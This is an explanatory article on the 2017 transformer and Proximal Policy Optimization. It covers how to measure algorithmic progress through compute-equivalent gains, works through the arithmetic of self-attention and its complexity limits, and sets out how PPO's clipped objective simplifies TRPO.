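# The Transformer and Proximal Policy Optimization as Large Algorithmic Advances in Deep Learning

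## What it means for an algorithm to be a large advance

The transformer and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) are algorithms used in deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers. Both date from the summer of 2017. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design for networks that process sequences such as sentences. The eight researchers, who worked at Google, tested it on machine translation and reported better translations after less training. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a method for training a network by trial and error. The five researchers, who worked at OpenAI, reported that PPO kept some of the benefits of an earlier, more complicated method while needing much simpler code.

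People who call either algorithm a large advance may mean that it reached a known result with less computation, that it made possible something that had been infeasible, or that almost everyone in the field adopted it. An algorithm can be a large advance in one of these senses but not another, and only the saving in computation has a standard unit of measurement.

### Training, loss and compute

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. To train a language model, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable. It repeats this over millions or billions of tokens.

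The loss is the average error of the predictions, so lower is better. Language models mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 1/2 gives 0.69 and a probability of 1/100 gives 4.6. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the source of the "Chinchilla" formula for predicting loss, represents this minimum loss with a constant that should equal the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text.

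Researchers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for transformers. Running the network forward takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. A model with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, whatever machine it runs on.

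Kaplan and colleagues also found that loss falls as a power law in compute. With a well-chosen model size and plenty of data, their fitted loss was proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. Because loss falls so slowly with compute, if a new method lowers the loss by only 5 per cent at equal compute, the old method would need nearly three times the compute to match it.

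Later versions of the formula subtract the floor first and apply the power law to the rest. They work well within the range of the data and less well outside it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The predictions grew worse as the gap in compute widened. The same problem can affect any claim about what an old algorithm would have needed at a scale where nobody ran it.

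### Recurrent networks

Before the transformer, the standard network for sequences was the recurrent network, which reads one position at a time and carries a memory forward. At each position t, it computes this memory, called the hidden state h_t, from the previous state h_(t−1) and the input at t (Vaswani et al., 2017). The most widely used form was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which adds learned gates that control how much of the old memory survives each step and how much new information enters it.

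A recurrent network cannot begin on word 500 until it has finished word 499, so it cannot make full use of a chip that can carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Processing several sentences in parallel helps, but fewer fit in memory when the sentences are long. Information from the first word must also persist through 499 updates to the network's internal state to reach the 500th. The transformer drops recurrence and connects positions directly through an operation called self-attention.

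### Policies, rewards and advantages

PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. After each action it receives a new state and a number called the reward, but it isn't given the correct action. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the agent earns 1 for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. The total reward over one play-through is the episode return, and the goal of training is to raise its average.

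Raw reward is a poor guide to which actions helped. From a strong position, even a mediocre move comes before plenty of reward. PPO therefore uses the advantage: how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same state. A second network, the value network, estimates V(s), the future reward that the policy usually collects from state s. The simplest estimate of the advantage is then

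r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose the value network puts the current state at 10, the action earns a reward of 1, and the next state has a value of 12. With γ at 0.99 the advantage is 1 + 11.88 − 10 = 2.88. The action did better than usual, and training raises its probability. Had the result been negative, training would have lowered it. PPO adds a cheap device called clipping, which removes the incentive to change such a probability too far in one update.

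### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers measure improvements in machine learning in units that do not convert into one another, such as points of translation quality, percentages of correct answers, and enemies shot in a video game. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain. The paper designed it for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but it suits any change of method. If the new method reaches some result with training compute C, and the old method needs compute C′ to reach the same result, the gain is C′/C. For example, if the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a given loss and the new one needs 20, the gain is 5.

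The gain from a new algorithm can depend on how much compute is used. Suppose the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a given loss and the new one needs 20, a gain of 5. To reach a lower loss, the old method needs 10,000 units and the new one 500, a gain of 20. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Here, f(100) = 5 and f(10,000) = 20.

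The power laws show when this happens. Write the loss above the floor as aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two equal and solving gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents α and β are equal, C cancels out and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the steeper curve, the gain grows with compute, without limit according to the formula. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains this with a graph of capability against compute for each method. The gain is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is constant only if they are parallel. Gundlach and colleagues found unequal exponents for LSTMs and transformers in experiments on small models.

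In the toy case, with the same exponents, the gain shrinks to 1 as compute falls to about half a unit, and below that the old method performs better. A laboratory that tested the new method only at that scale would have rejected it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that this happens with real algorithms, which is a good reason to distrust any figure for a gain reported without the compute at which it was measured.

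The measured gain also depends on when the older method's training is taken to end. In an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the modern wave of interest in neural networks, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. But AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through its data and had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown note that the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that both methods train optimally, though they relied on other people's published results and often could give only a lower bound. They also warn that a fivefold gain on one test is worth less than five times the compute in general, since extra compute tends to help with many tasks and a particular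 technique may help with few.

### Three budgets in reinforcement learning

The recipe assumes a score that improves steadily with compute, but in reinforcement learning the average return often does not. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, use the game StarPilot to explain why. An agent needs some ability to aim and dodge before it can score 5 or 10, but little more to score 15 or 20, so the game's scoring makes the learning curve uneven. They replaced the return with intrinsic performance, defined as the least compute that a model of any size in the same family needs to reach that return. With this measure, they recovered smooth power laws in model size and in the number of interactions with the environment. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes the field as lacking a guiding principle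 for predictable scaling, and gets better predictions from a variant of the Elo rating used in chess than from the average return.

A sample-efficient method needs few interactions with its environment to reach a given score, but it may still need a lot of compute. Suppose method A learns a task in 1 million interactions and uses 50 units of compute on each, while method B takes 5 million interactions at 4 units each. A is five times as sample-efficient, but it uses 50 million units of compute to B's 20 million. Someone training a physical robot, which moves in real time and wears out, would want A, while someone with a fast simulator would probably want B.

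PPO is a real example of B. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared it on 18 simulated control tasks with two later algorithms: SAC, which stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. Both generally needed fewer interactions than PPO, but PPO often reached a competitive score in less time because it ran many copies of the simulator in parallel. The comparison used each algorithm in its common form, and other researchers are working on parallel versions of SAC. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) tested one such version on walking robots and matched PPO's reward but not its speed, partly because SAC performs many more parameter updates for each step in the environment.

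An algorithm that learns more from each interaction does not always take longer to train. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a method whose updates take more computation than PPO's, but it learns enough from each interaction to train faster overall. Counting only the network's FLOP can also leave out much of the computation. *CaRL* (2025) used PPO to train a driving policy with a network of only 2 million parameters. At that size, most of the computation takes place in the surrounding code, and a faster simulator improves the result for a given budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises researchers to report every relevant budget, which is sound, but it means that no single ratio can settle how much better one algorithm is than another.

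### Feasibility and adoption

If the old method's performance levels off below the target, no value of C′ exists and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Even when C′ exists, it may be too large for anyone to afford. Hernandez and Brown thought this was the chief weakness of their own measurement. Their 44-fold saving starts from AlexNet, so it excludes whatever made AlexNet possible. They also guess that simply enlarging DQN, a 2013 algorithm that learned to play Atari games, until it played the board game Go as well as AlphaGo could have required 1,000 times the compute or more. They conclude that new capabilities probably account for more of the progress in AI than the measured savings do. The argument is plausible, but it rests on hypothetical training runs.

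An algorithm can also make more things feasible without saving any FLOP. Training spread across many chips may finish in days, while the same arithmetic done in sequence would take months. Two algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues mention look minor when measured by the FLOP they save. FlashAttention organises the transformer's calculations in a way that cuts time and energy but leaves the FLOP count unchanged. RMSNorm keeps the numbers inside a network in range, which saves little compute but makes training more stable.

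Adoption is the most visible sign of a large advance, but also the hardest to interpret. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) calls PPO the de facto standard for training robots in simulation before deployment, largely because it is easy to scale across parallel simulators. Yet robotics researchers also regard PPO as sample-inefficient. Schulman and colleagues presented it in 2017 as more sample-efficient than the policy-gradient methods of the day, but SAC, which is generally more sample-efficient than PPO, came a year later. PPO's popularity is also partly self-reinforcing. It is often the only algorithm that common robot-learning frameworks support, so many of its users may never have compared it with an alternative.

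## How the transformer works and what it removed

### The bottleneck in recurrent networks

The equations of the LSTM show where the delay arises. With x_t for the input vector at step t, the forget gate, which scales the old memory, is

f_t = σ(W_f x_t + R_f h_(t−1) + b_f),

where W_f and R_f are learned matrices, b_f is a learned vector and σ squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. An input gate i_t, an output gate o_t and a candidate for the new memory, c̃_t, have almost the same form, each with its own matrices. The memory then becomes c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ c̃_t, where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and the new hidden state is h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t).

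Each step therefore takes eight matrix multiplications. Four of them use only the input, and because the whole sentence is available during training, a program can do these for many words at once. The other four use h_(t−1), so they must wait for step t−1 to finish. The program must also go through the steps one at a time, in reverse, to calculate the corrections to the parameters.

In *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs*, Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom (2016) measured how fast an LSTM runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most researchers use to train neural networks. Their LSTM had a hidden state of 512 numbers and processed 64 sequences at a time. Straightforward code reached about 0.4 trillion FLOP per second on a chip capable of 5.8 trillion. Merging small multiplications into larger ones and overlapping the work of four stacked layers cut the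 average time for one step of one layer from 777 to 70 microseconds. At that speed, the best LSTM code of 2016 ran at roughly two-thirds of the chip's peak.

The parallelism came mainly from processing 64 sequences at once and from working on different layers at the same time, while the steps within each sequence still ran in order. Large batches have drawbacks besides memory use. Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, point out that the network gets fewer updates in a given time and that earlier research had linked large batches to worse performance on new data.

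### Queries, keys and values

A transformer also begins with a vector for each token (512 numbers long in the 2017 base model), but in each layer every position collects information directly from the others. Uszkoreit (2017) gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river" in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog. A recurrent network reading from left to right must process every word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine which kind of bank is meant. A transformer can connect the two words in one step, and Uszkoreit reports that the English-French model did so.

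The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices learned in training, which produces a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes the information that would be useful at that position, the key describes the information the position can provide, and the value is the information itself. These roles are an interpretation of the arithmetic and are not assigned by hand.

To update one position, the network scores every position by taking the dot product of the updated position's query with that position's key (it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results). It divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in each key. It then applies the softmax function, which replaces each score s with e^s and divides each result by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The updated position's output is the weighted average of all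 the values.

With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK^T/√d_k)V.

The product QK^T contains the score for every pair of positions. No score depends on any other, so a GPU can calculate them all at the same time.

Take the three tokens "the", "river" and "bank", with invented vectors of length 2. For "bank", the query is (1, 2). Its dot product with the key of "the" is 1×1 + 2×0 = 1, with the key of "river" 1×0 + 2×2 = 4, and with its own key 1×1 + 2×1 = 3. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71, 2.83 and 2.12. The exponentials are 2.03, 16.92 and 8.34, which add up to 27.29, so the weights are 0.07, 0.62 and 0.31. The output is

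0.07 × (1, 0) + 0.62 × (0, 4) + 0.31 × (2, 2) ≈ (0.69, 3.09).

Most of it comes from "river". The same procedure for the other two tokens completes the table.

| Token | Query | Key | Value | Weights on "the", "river", "bank" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | (1.00, 2.41) |
| river | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | 0.45, 0.11, 0.45 | (1.34, 1.33) |
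| bank | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.07, 0.62, 0.31 | (0.69, 3.09) |

The division by √d_k hardly matters with vectors this short, but it does with longer ones. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. In the 2017 model d_k was 64, so a typical score would be about 8 in size before scaling. If there are only two positions and their scores differ by 8, softmax gives one of them a weight of 0.9997. A small change in the scores barely moves that weight, so training gets almost no signal about how to improve them. After division by 8, the scores differ by 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the same small change has nearly 600 times the effect. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products had done badly with long keys in earlier work.

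### The rest of the layer

With one set of weights, each position gets a single average, which blurs together information from different positions. The transformer therefore runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The base model has eight heads with keys and values of length 64. It joins their outputs into a vector of 512 numbers and multiplies that by another learned matrix. Because each head is narrow, eight of them take about as much computation as one head of full width. In the 2017 tests, a single head scored 0.9 points lower than the best setting on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. Using 32 heads was also slightly worse than using eight.

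After attention comes a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2.

The feed-forward network expands each token's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative numbers with zero and reduces the result back to 512. It uses the same matrices at every position. Positions exchange information only through attention, but the feed-forward network holds about two-thirds of the parameters in an encoder layer. If the token vectors have length d, the two feed-forward matrices have 8d² parameters in total and the four attention matrices (for queries, keys, values and output) have 4d².

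Each of these two components has a residual connection, which adds the component's input to its output. The network then normalises the sum, giving LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). The addition gives the corrections a direct route back to the early layers. Normalisation subtracts the average of the 512 numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift, so that the numbers do not grow or shrink from layer to layer.

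Nothing so far depends on word order. Attention would give "dog" the same output in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The transformer therefore adds a positional encoding to each token's vector at the start. The encoding consists of sines and cosines of the position, with wavelengths from about 6 positions to about 63,000. Vaswani and colleagues chose these functions because the encoding of position p + k is a linear function of the encoding of position p for any fixed distance k, which they thought would help the network learn to attend by relative position. They also tried learning a vector for each position during training and got nearly identical results.

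### The decoder's mask

The 2017 model has a six-layer encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a six-layer decoder, which produces the translation. Each decoder layer has an additional attention step, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values come from the encoder's output.

The decoder's self-attention also has a mask. Before the softmax, the network sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero. With a mask in the three-token example, "the" could attend only to itself, so its output would be its own value, (1, 0). The weights for "river" would be 0.80 on "the" and 0.20 on itself, for an output of (0.80, 0.78). The output for "bank", the last token, would not change.

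The mask allows the decoder to train on a whole sentence at once. During training the correct translation is already known, so the program feeds in all of it, shifted by one position, and predicts every word in a single pass. When the network predicts the tenth word, the mask limits it to the source sentence and the first nine words of the translation, so it cannot copy the tenth word from the input.

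When the trained model translates a new sentence, there is no finished translation to feed in, so the decoder generates one token, adds it to its input and runs again. The transformer removed the sequential bottleneck from training and from processing the input, but it still generates output one token at a time, as a recurrent network does.

### The cost of a layer

Vaswani and colleagues made a theoretical case for self-attention by comparing it with other layer types on three quantities: the number of operations in a layer, the minimum number of sequential steps, and the longest path a signal must travel between two positions. For a sentence of n = 50 tokens, each represented by a vector of length d = 512, their formulas give these values:

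| | Self-attention | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per layer | n²d ≈ 1.3 million | nd² ≈ 13 million |
| Sequential steps | 1 | 50 |
| Longest path | 1 | about 50 |

Self-attention's n²d term comes from taking a dot product, which requires d multiplications, for each of n² pairs of positions. The recurrent layer's nd² term comes from multiplying a vector by a d × d matrix at each of n steps. The ratio of the first term to the second is n/d. With d = 512, self-attention therefore needs about a tenth as much computation as a recurrent layer at 50 tokens, the same amount at 512, and ten times as much at 5,120. "Attention Is All You Need" notes that sentences in machine translation are usually shorter than d.

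The formulas give only the rate of growth and leave out constant factors. They also leave out most of a transformer layer. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) includes the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, and arrives at a cost of order n²d + nd². The feed-forward network adds more of the second term. For the sentence of 50 tokens, a full encoder layer takes these multiplications:

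- the four attention matrices, 4nd² ≈ 52 million
- the feed-forward network, 8nd² ≈ 105 million
- the scores and the weighted averages, 2n²d ≈ 2.6 million

The total is about 160 million, and the part in the 2017 comparison is less than 2 per cent of it. An LSTM layer of the same width does eight matrix multiplications per step, which take 8nd², or about 105 million. The transformer layer therefore needs about one and a half times as much arithmetic as the LSTM layer when everything is counted, whereas the published formulas give a tenth as much.

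This does not make the transformer less efficient, because its layer also has one and a half times as many parameters. On short texts, both networks do about one multiplication per parameter for each token, and six FLOP per parameter per token is a fair approximation for either. If a transformer reaches a given loss with less compute, it must need fewer parameters or fewer tokens. Operation counts cannot show whether it does, because they do not measure quality. A compute-equivalent gain therefore has to be estimated from trained networks.

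### Long texts

The n² term matters once the text is long enough. In the full count for an encoder layer, attention takes as much computation as everything else when 2n²d = 12nd², or n = 6d, which is about 3,000 tokens for d = 512. A masked layer can skip about half the pairs, which moves the point to n = 12d. This matches Kaplan and colleagues' rule that length-dependent computation is relatively small if d is greater than n/12. Wider networks can therefore handle longer texts before attention dominates. Well beyond that point, doubling the text nearly quadruples the layer's computation, whereas an LSTM's computation only doubles.

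*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves that computing exact self-attention takes essentially quadratic time in the length of the input unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This hypothesis is a widely used conjecture that no algorithm for the satisfiability problem in logic is much faster than trying every possibility. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether two sets of n vectors of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each set, whose dot product is zero. A subquadratic method for attention would lead to a subquadratic method for this problem, which the conjecture rules out.

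The result also covers approximations whose error must stay within a fixed percentage of each output. For softmax attention, it does not cover approximations whose error only has to stay below a fixed absolute size. The theorem applies to methods that must work on every possible input, including inputs built to be difficult, so a shortcut could fail on those and still work well on ordinary text.

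Some tasks need the comparisons. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) shows that a transformer with one layer and one head can solve certain problems of finding similar documents and that, under similar conjectures, no algorithm can solve them in less than quadratic time. Any faster network, including an LSTM of fixed size, must therefore fail on some large instances.

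Attention can be calculated without keeping the whole n × n table of scores in memory, as the obvious method does. Rabe and Staats (2021) showed how in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*. In outline, their program goes through the keys in turn, keeps running totals of the exponentials and of the weighted values, and divides the second total by the first at the end. At 16,384 tokens, this cut the memory overhead 59-fold when running a network and 32-fold when training one, but the number of operations still grows quadratically with the number of tokens.

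### Sequential steps

The comparison of sequential steps is more reliable than the comparison of operations. A real transformer takes more than one step, since its layers run in order and each feed-forward network needs the output of attention, but the number of steps depends on the depth of the network and not on the length of the text. A six-layer encoder runs six layers in sequence whether the text has 50 tokens or 5,000, while a four-layer LSTM needs at least 53 steps for 50 tokens and 5,003 for 5,000, even if its layers overlap. The transformer therefore suits parallel hardware even if it does more arithmetic in total.

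Recurrence alone is not the obstacle, though. Martin and Cundy showed in September 2017 that a recurrent network can train in parallel if each state is a linear function of the one before, as in h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t. Two such steps combine into

h_2 = a_2 a_1 h_0 + (a_2 b_1 + b_2),

which is again a multiple of the starting state plus a constant. A program can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and cover 50 steps in about six rounds. This method, called a parallel scan, fails for the LSTM because h_(t−1) passes through σ and tanh inside the gates, and two such steps do not combine into one of the same form. The scan also has overheads. In tests with constant memory use, where shorter sequences meant larger batches, it slowed training down at 16 and 256 steps and only paid off clearly on long sequences, with a speed-up of up to nine times at 65,536.

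In *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024) made the LSTM fit the method by removing h_(t−1) from its gates, so that each gate depends only on the current input. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) kept the gates nonlinear. Their program guesses all the hidden states at once, replaces the nonlinear equations with linear approximations around the guess, solves those with a parallel scan and repeats. Three rounds were enough for the networks they tested, though another recurrent cell might need many more. The program ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step one, but they had to simplify the LSTM's matrices to limit the extra computation. They trained LSTM-style models with 7 billion parameters whose predictions were about as good as those of transformers of similar size. Even so, *ParaTTT* (2026) describes a nonlinear recurrent network from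 the same year, M²RNN, that still trains step by step.

Researchers keep returning to nonlinear recurrence partly because networks designed for parallel training are theoretically limited in what they can compute. With a fixed number of layers, such a network can carry out only a limited number of dependent calculations in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that transformers with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth could solve, however long the input. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, these transformers cannot exactly solve arbitrarily large systems of linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design equally easy to parallelise will have similar limits. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) likewise groups linear recurrent networks with transformers, in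 complexity classes that theorists believe to be weaker than that of general nonlinear recurrent networks.

The limit applies to sufficiently large inputs, so a transformer could still solve every case anyone needs. The limit also does not cover a decoder that reads its own earlier output. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) notes that a transformer that generates intermediate steps sequentially can solve problems that a single pass cannot. The 2017 design still generates output token by token, which is slow but restores some of the sequential computation that the layers lack.

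### Path length

Finally, Vaswani and colleagues argued in 2017, citing earlier work on recurrent networks, that shorter paths between tokens make distant relationships easier to learn. For a recurrent network to learn how the last of 50 tokens depends on the first, the correction has to travel back through all 49 updates between them. In self-attention, the distance between any two tokens is always 1.

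In *Why Self-Attention?* (2018), Tang, Müller and colleagues tested this on English-to-German translation, where a verb must agree with a subject that may be many words away. They gave each trained network a correct translation and a copy in which the verb was wrongly singular or plural, and counted how often it gave the correct one a higher probability. For subjects more than ten words from the verb, the transformer was right 97.1 per cent of the time and the stronger of two recurrent networks 96.3 per cent. A convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in stages, was right 84.9 per cent of the time, even though it also has shorter paths than a recurrent one. At distances of 13 words or more, the stronger recurrent network matched or beat the transformer.

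The transformer's lead could also have come from its other components. Tang and colleagues later gave all three designs the same number of layers and added features such as multiple heads and feed-forward layers to the recurrent and convolutional networks. The recurrent network then scored 96.9 per cent and the transformer 96.6. The transformer chose the right meaning of an ambiguous word more often, by 90.3 per cent to 84.0 in the original German-English test and by 89.1 to 88.1 after the designs were matched.

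These results are evidence against path length as the explanation for the transformer's better translations, but weaker evidence against the general principle. The recurrent networks in the test already had a short route to every source word through attention between the decoder and the encoder, and few distances within a single sentence are much longer than 20 words. In a document of several thousand tokens, a recurrent network's path would be a hundred times longer.

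## How PPO works and what it simplified

### The policy gradient

PPO is a policy gradient method. A method of this kind runs the current policy for a while, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and then moves the network's parameters in the direction

g = average of A · ∇log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, A is the action's estimated advantage, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the log of that probability fastest.

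The formula holds only for actions that the current policy chose. Once the parameters change, the batch of experience comes from an older policy, so the standard methods make one update and discard the batch. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this is true even of A3C, a 2016 method that runs many copies of the environment in parallel. The copies collect experience faster, but A3C still uses each batch for only one update.

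The obvious remedy is to make several updates from the same batch, but "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" reports that this often ruins the policy by changing it too much. Each update tries to increase A · log π(a|s), which, when A is negative, grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. Repeated updates can therefore reduce an action's probability to almost zero because it did slightly worse than average once. The damaged policy then collects the next batch. An image classifier still trains on the same images after a bad update, but a game-playing agent that can no longer dodge will only collect experience from the first few seconds of the game.

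### The surrogate objective

To reuse a batch, the algorithm has to allow for the difference between the policy that collected it and the policy it is now training. It does this with the probability ratio

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

which equals 1 before the first update. If the old policy chose an action 20 per cent of the time and the new one would choose it 30 per cent of the time, r is 1.5 and each occurrence in the batch counts one and a half times. The average of rA over the batch is the surrogate objective, an estimate from old data of how much the new policy improves on the old one. (In the earlier formula for the advantage r stood for the reward; from here on it is the ratio.)

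The ratio corrects for the change in the agent's choice of actions, but not for the change in the states it visits. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) starts from an exact formula for the improvement, which averages the old policy's advantages over the states that the new policy would visit. The surrogate instead averages over the states that the old policy visited. At r = 1 the surrogate and the true return have the same slope, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other, but the matching slopes don't determine how small the step must be.

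An algorithm could also correct for the states by multiplying the ratios of all earlier actions in the episode. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* that such products can compound and make the estimates extremely noisy. For example, a hundred ratios of 1.1 multiply to nearly 14,000. PPO and its predecessor both use a single ratio instead and are designed to keep the new policy close to the old one.

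### Trust Region Policy Optimization

The predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one state, this is the sum over all actions of π_old(a|s) · log(π_old(a|s)/π_new(a|s)), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. Schulman and colleagues proved in the TRPO paper that

new return ≥ surrogate estimate of the new return − C · (largest KL divergence in any state),

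with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards and ε is the size of the largest advantage. An algorithm that maximised the right-hand side at every update would never make the policy worse, assuming that it knew the advantages exactly.

The guarantee is too cautious to use directly. With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, C is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 396. The surrogate gain cannot exceed 100 in this case, because the discounted visits to all states add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a limit, maximising the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence below a chosen value δ. It limits the average divergence over the states in the batch, because limiting it in every state is impractical. Because of these changes and errors in the estimated advantages, the theorem does not cover the practical algorithm. In the original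 tests δ was 0.01, which would let the probabilities of two equally likely actions shift to about 57 and 43 per cent.

A fixed limit worked better than a fixed penalty in those tests. The older natural policy gradient method, which uses a fixed penalty, did well on two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forwards.

To find the best step within the limit, TRPO uses a linear approximation of the surrogate and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. The Fisher information matrix F describes the curvature of the KL divergence, and the best direction is F⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the surrogate. F has one row and one column for every parameter, so even the small network in the TRPO paper's Atari tests, with 33,500 parameters, would have needed a matrix of 1.1 billion entries. TRPO avoids building F by using the conjugate gradient algorithm, which solves Fx = g approximately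 using only products of F with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as one gradient, and Schulman and colleagues found that ten were enough.

The last stage is a line search. TRPO calculates how far it can move in the chosen direction before the approximate divergence reaches δ, then tests the actual surrogate and the actual divergence at that point. According to *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the algorithm keeps shortening the step until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within the limit. Without this check, TRPO occasionally took a step that badly degraded the policy.

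### Clipping

PPO drops the limit and changes the objective instead. Each action in the batch contributes the term

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where the clip function leaves r alone inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and replaces it with the nearest end of the range outside it. (This ε is a setting and has nothing to do with the ε in TRPO's bound.) The paper suggests ε = 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2. PPO averages the terms and increases the average with ordinary gradient steps.

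| Advantage | r | rA | Clipped version | Term | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | remains |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | remains |

With an advantage of +1 and r = 1.5, the policy has already made a good action 50 per cent more probable. The term stays at 1.2 if r rises further, so its gradient is zero and it no longer pushes the probability up. The gradient is also zero for a bad action whose probability has already halved. In the other two rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, which can happen because the same parameters serve every state and an update that helps in one may harm another. The gradient in those rows is not zero, and it pushes the probability back.

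The minimum preserves this correction. Without it, a bad action at r = 1.5 would contribute a constant −1.2, and training would have no signal to undo the mistake. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested PPO without the minimum and found that it performed extremely badly.

The minimum also makes the objective pessimistic, since the clipped objective can never exceed the plain surrogate. Clipping limits how much a policy change can raise the objective, but not how much it can lower it. However, the clipped objective is a lower bound on the surrogate, whereas TRPO's inequality gives a lower bound on the return. If the surrogate overestimates the return because the new policy would reach different states, the clipped objective may overestimate it too.

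### The penalty version

The PPO paper also describes a version with a KL penalty, whose objective is the average of rA − β · KL. A fixed β is hard to choose because the right value varies between problems, and even between stages of training on one problem. The algorithm therefore adjusts β after each batch. It doubles β if the KL divergence is more than 1.5 times a target value, and halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5.

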